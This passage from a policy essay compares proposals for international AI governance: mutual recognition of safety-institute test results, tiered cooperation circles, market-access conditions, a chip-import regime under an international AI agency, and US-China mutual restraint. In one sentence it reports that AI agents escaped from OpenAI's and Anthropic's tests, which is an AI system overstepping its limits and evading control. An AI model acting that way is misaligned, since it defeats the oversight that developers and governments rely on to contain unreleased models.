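A wider allied group could test more models in more languages. The international network already has ten members. Assessing each other in pairs would require 45 bilateral arrangements, so a joint team of assessors would be more practical. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests tiers of membership, with established institutes at the core. In a recognition agreement, core members could issue results and the others could use them, as Common Criteria members do with security certificates.

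Zelikow and colleagues propose organising cooperation in circles. The smallest would begin with the British and American institutes and handle sensitive work on how enemies might use AI. They advise against automatically extending this circle to all the Five Eyes countries. A larger circle would include countries that supply chips and other essential infrastructure, along with a broader community of safety institutes. The widest would support shared scientific reports.

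Recognition of unclassified test results fits best in the community of safety institutes. Making membership of the smallest circle a condition of recognition would be a mistake, because most governments would then have to trust evidence they were not allowed to see. Zelikow and colleagues wrote in December 2024, when the United States and Britain were already testing models together, and a plan that starts from that partnership looks less secure after the events of 2026.

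Zelikow and colleagues think China could join the larger circle if it created a suitable institute. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates the mostly allied signatories of the Seoul Declaration high for responsiveness but low for legitimacy, and considers them suited to agreeing on safety thresholds. It rates a group that also includes China medium on both, and considers it better suited to agreeing on basic safety measures, such as incident response plans.

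The United States and China have little use for mutual recognition at present. American models are not officially released in China, so Chinese regulators have no decisions to make that might need an American test. Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of test methods. That would suit both governments better than mutual recognition.

Better verification could eventually support a more extensive agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up research on ways for parties that distrust each other to verify compliance with an agreement. They also recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Chinese officials would probably see that as the containment they already suspect and be less willing to accept verification.

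### Market access, chips and mutual restraint

Recognition helps governments use evidence, but it gives a reluctant developer or government little reason to produce any. Other proposals start with that problem.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet agreed requirements (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). These would include compulsory tests before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr see the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 as an opportunity to agree on a common agenda.

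A condition on market access would create the incentive that recognition lacks, because few developers would want to lose so many customers. The condition would only work if members recognised each other's test results. If Japan, Brazil and India each insisted on repeating the same test, developers would face long delays, and smaller members would have to build institutes they could not afford. The coalition could start by recognising test results and add the condition later.

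A recognition agreement's weakness is that its members may not act together under pressure. A developer could withdraw its best model from their markets, and member governments would have to explain to their own companies why foreign competitors had better tools. The US government might threaten tariffs, as it has done over European fines. Members would also struggle to keep out open models.

Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international AI agency would help harmonise those rules and monitor compliance. To enforce this, a Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a regime certified by the agency from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies might also combine their largest training projects in a public-private partnership.

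Under mutual recognition, Japan would have to judge the British, American and European testers separately, whereas Belfield's agency would make one assessment for everyone. The agency could also attach a serious penalty to failure. He argues that the plan is feasible because only five to ten companies can afford frontier training and many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three firms. He says it would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to make frontier models with far less computing power or to spread training across many sites.

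The import ban would also be weakest against the United States and China, where it would matter most. The United States dominates the design of advanced chips, so other countries could hardly use a ban to make it accept the agency, and China has been developing its own chips. The ban would work much better on countries that depend on imported chips, but many of them have no frontier developers. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and sees the testing network as an early step towards the agency. Agreed methods and peer assessments would help prepare for the agency, and would be useful even if it were never created.

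Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and that others can verify, report and independently audit those constraints.

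Restraint would address the danger from unreleased models, which recognition of test results largely does not. A British report on Alder helps the EU decide what to do with a finished model, but it does not limit what the developer builds next or uses internally. Agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests before any customer was involved.

Whether restraint is rational depends heavily on what each government expects from a race. If both expect disaster, each has good reason to hold back as long as the other does. If either expects to win safely, it has a reason to continue. Even a government that prefers restraint may race because it fears the other will cheat. Verification can reduce that fear but cannot change a government's belief that it would win. Under a recognition agreement, rivals can keep building models while sharing evidence about them, so they do not have to agree on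 how a race would end.
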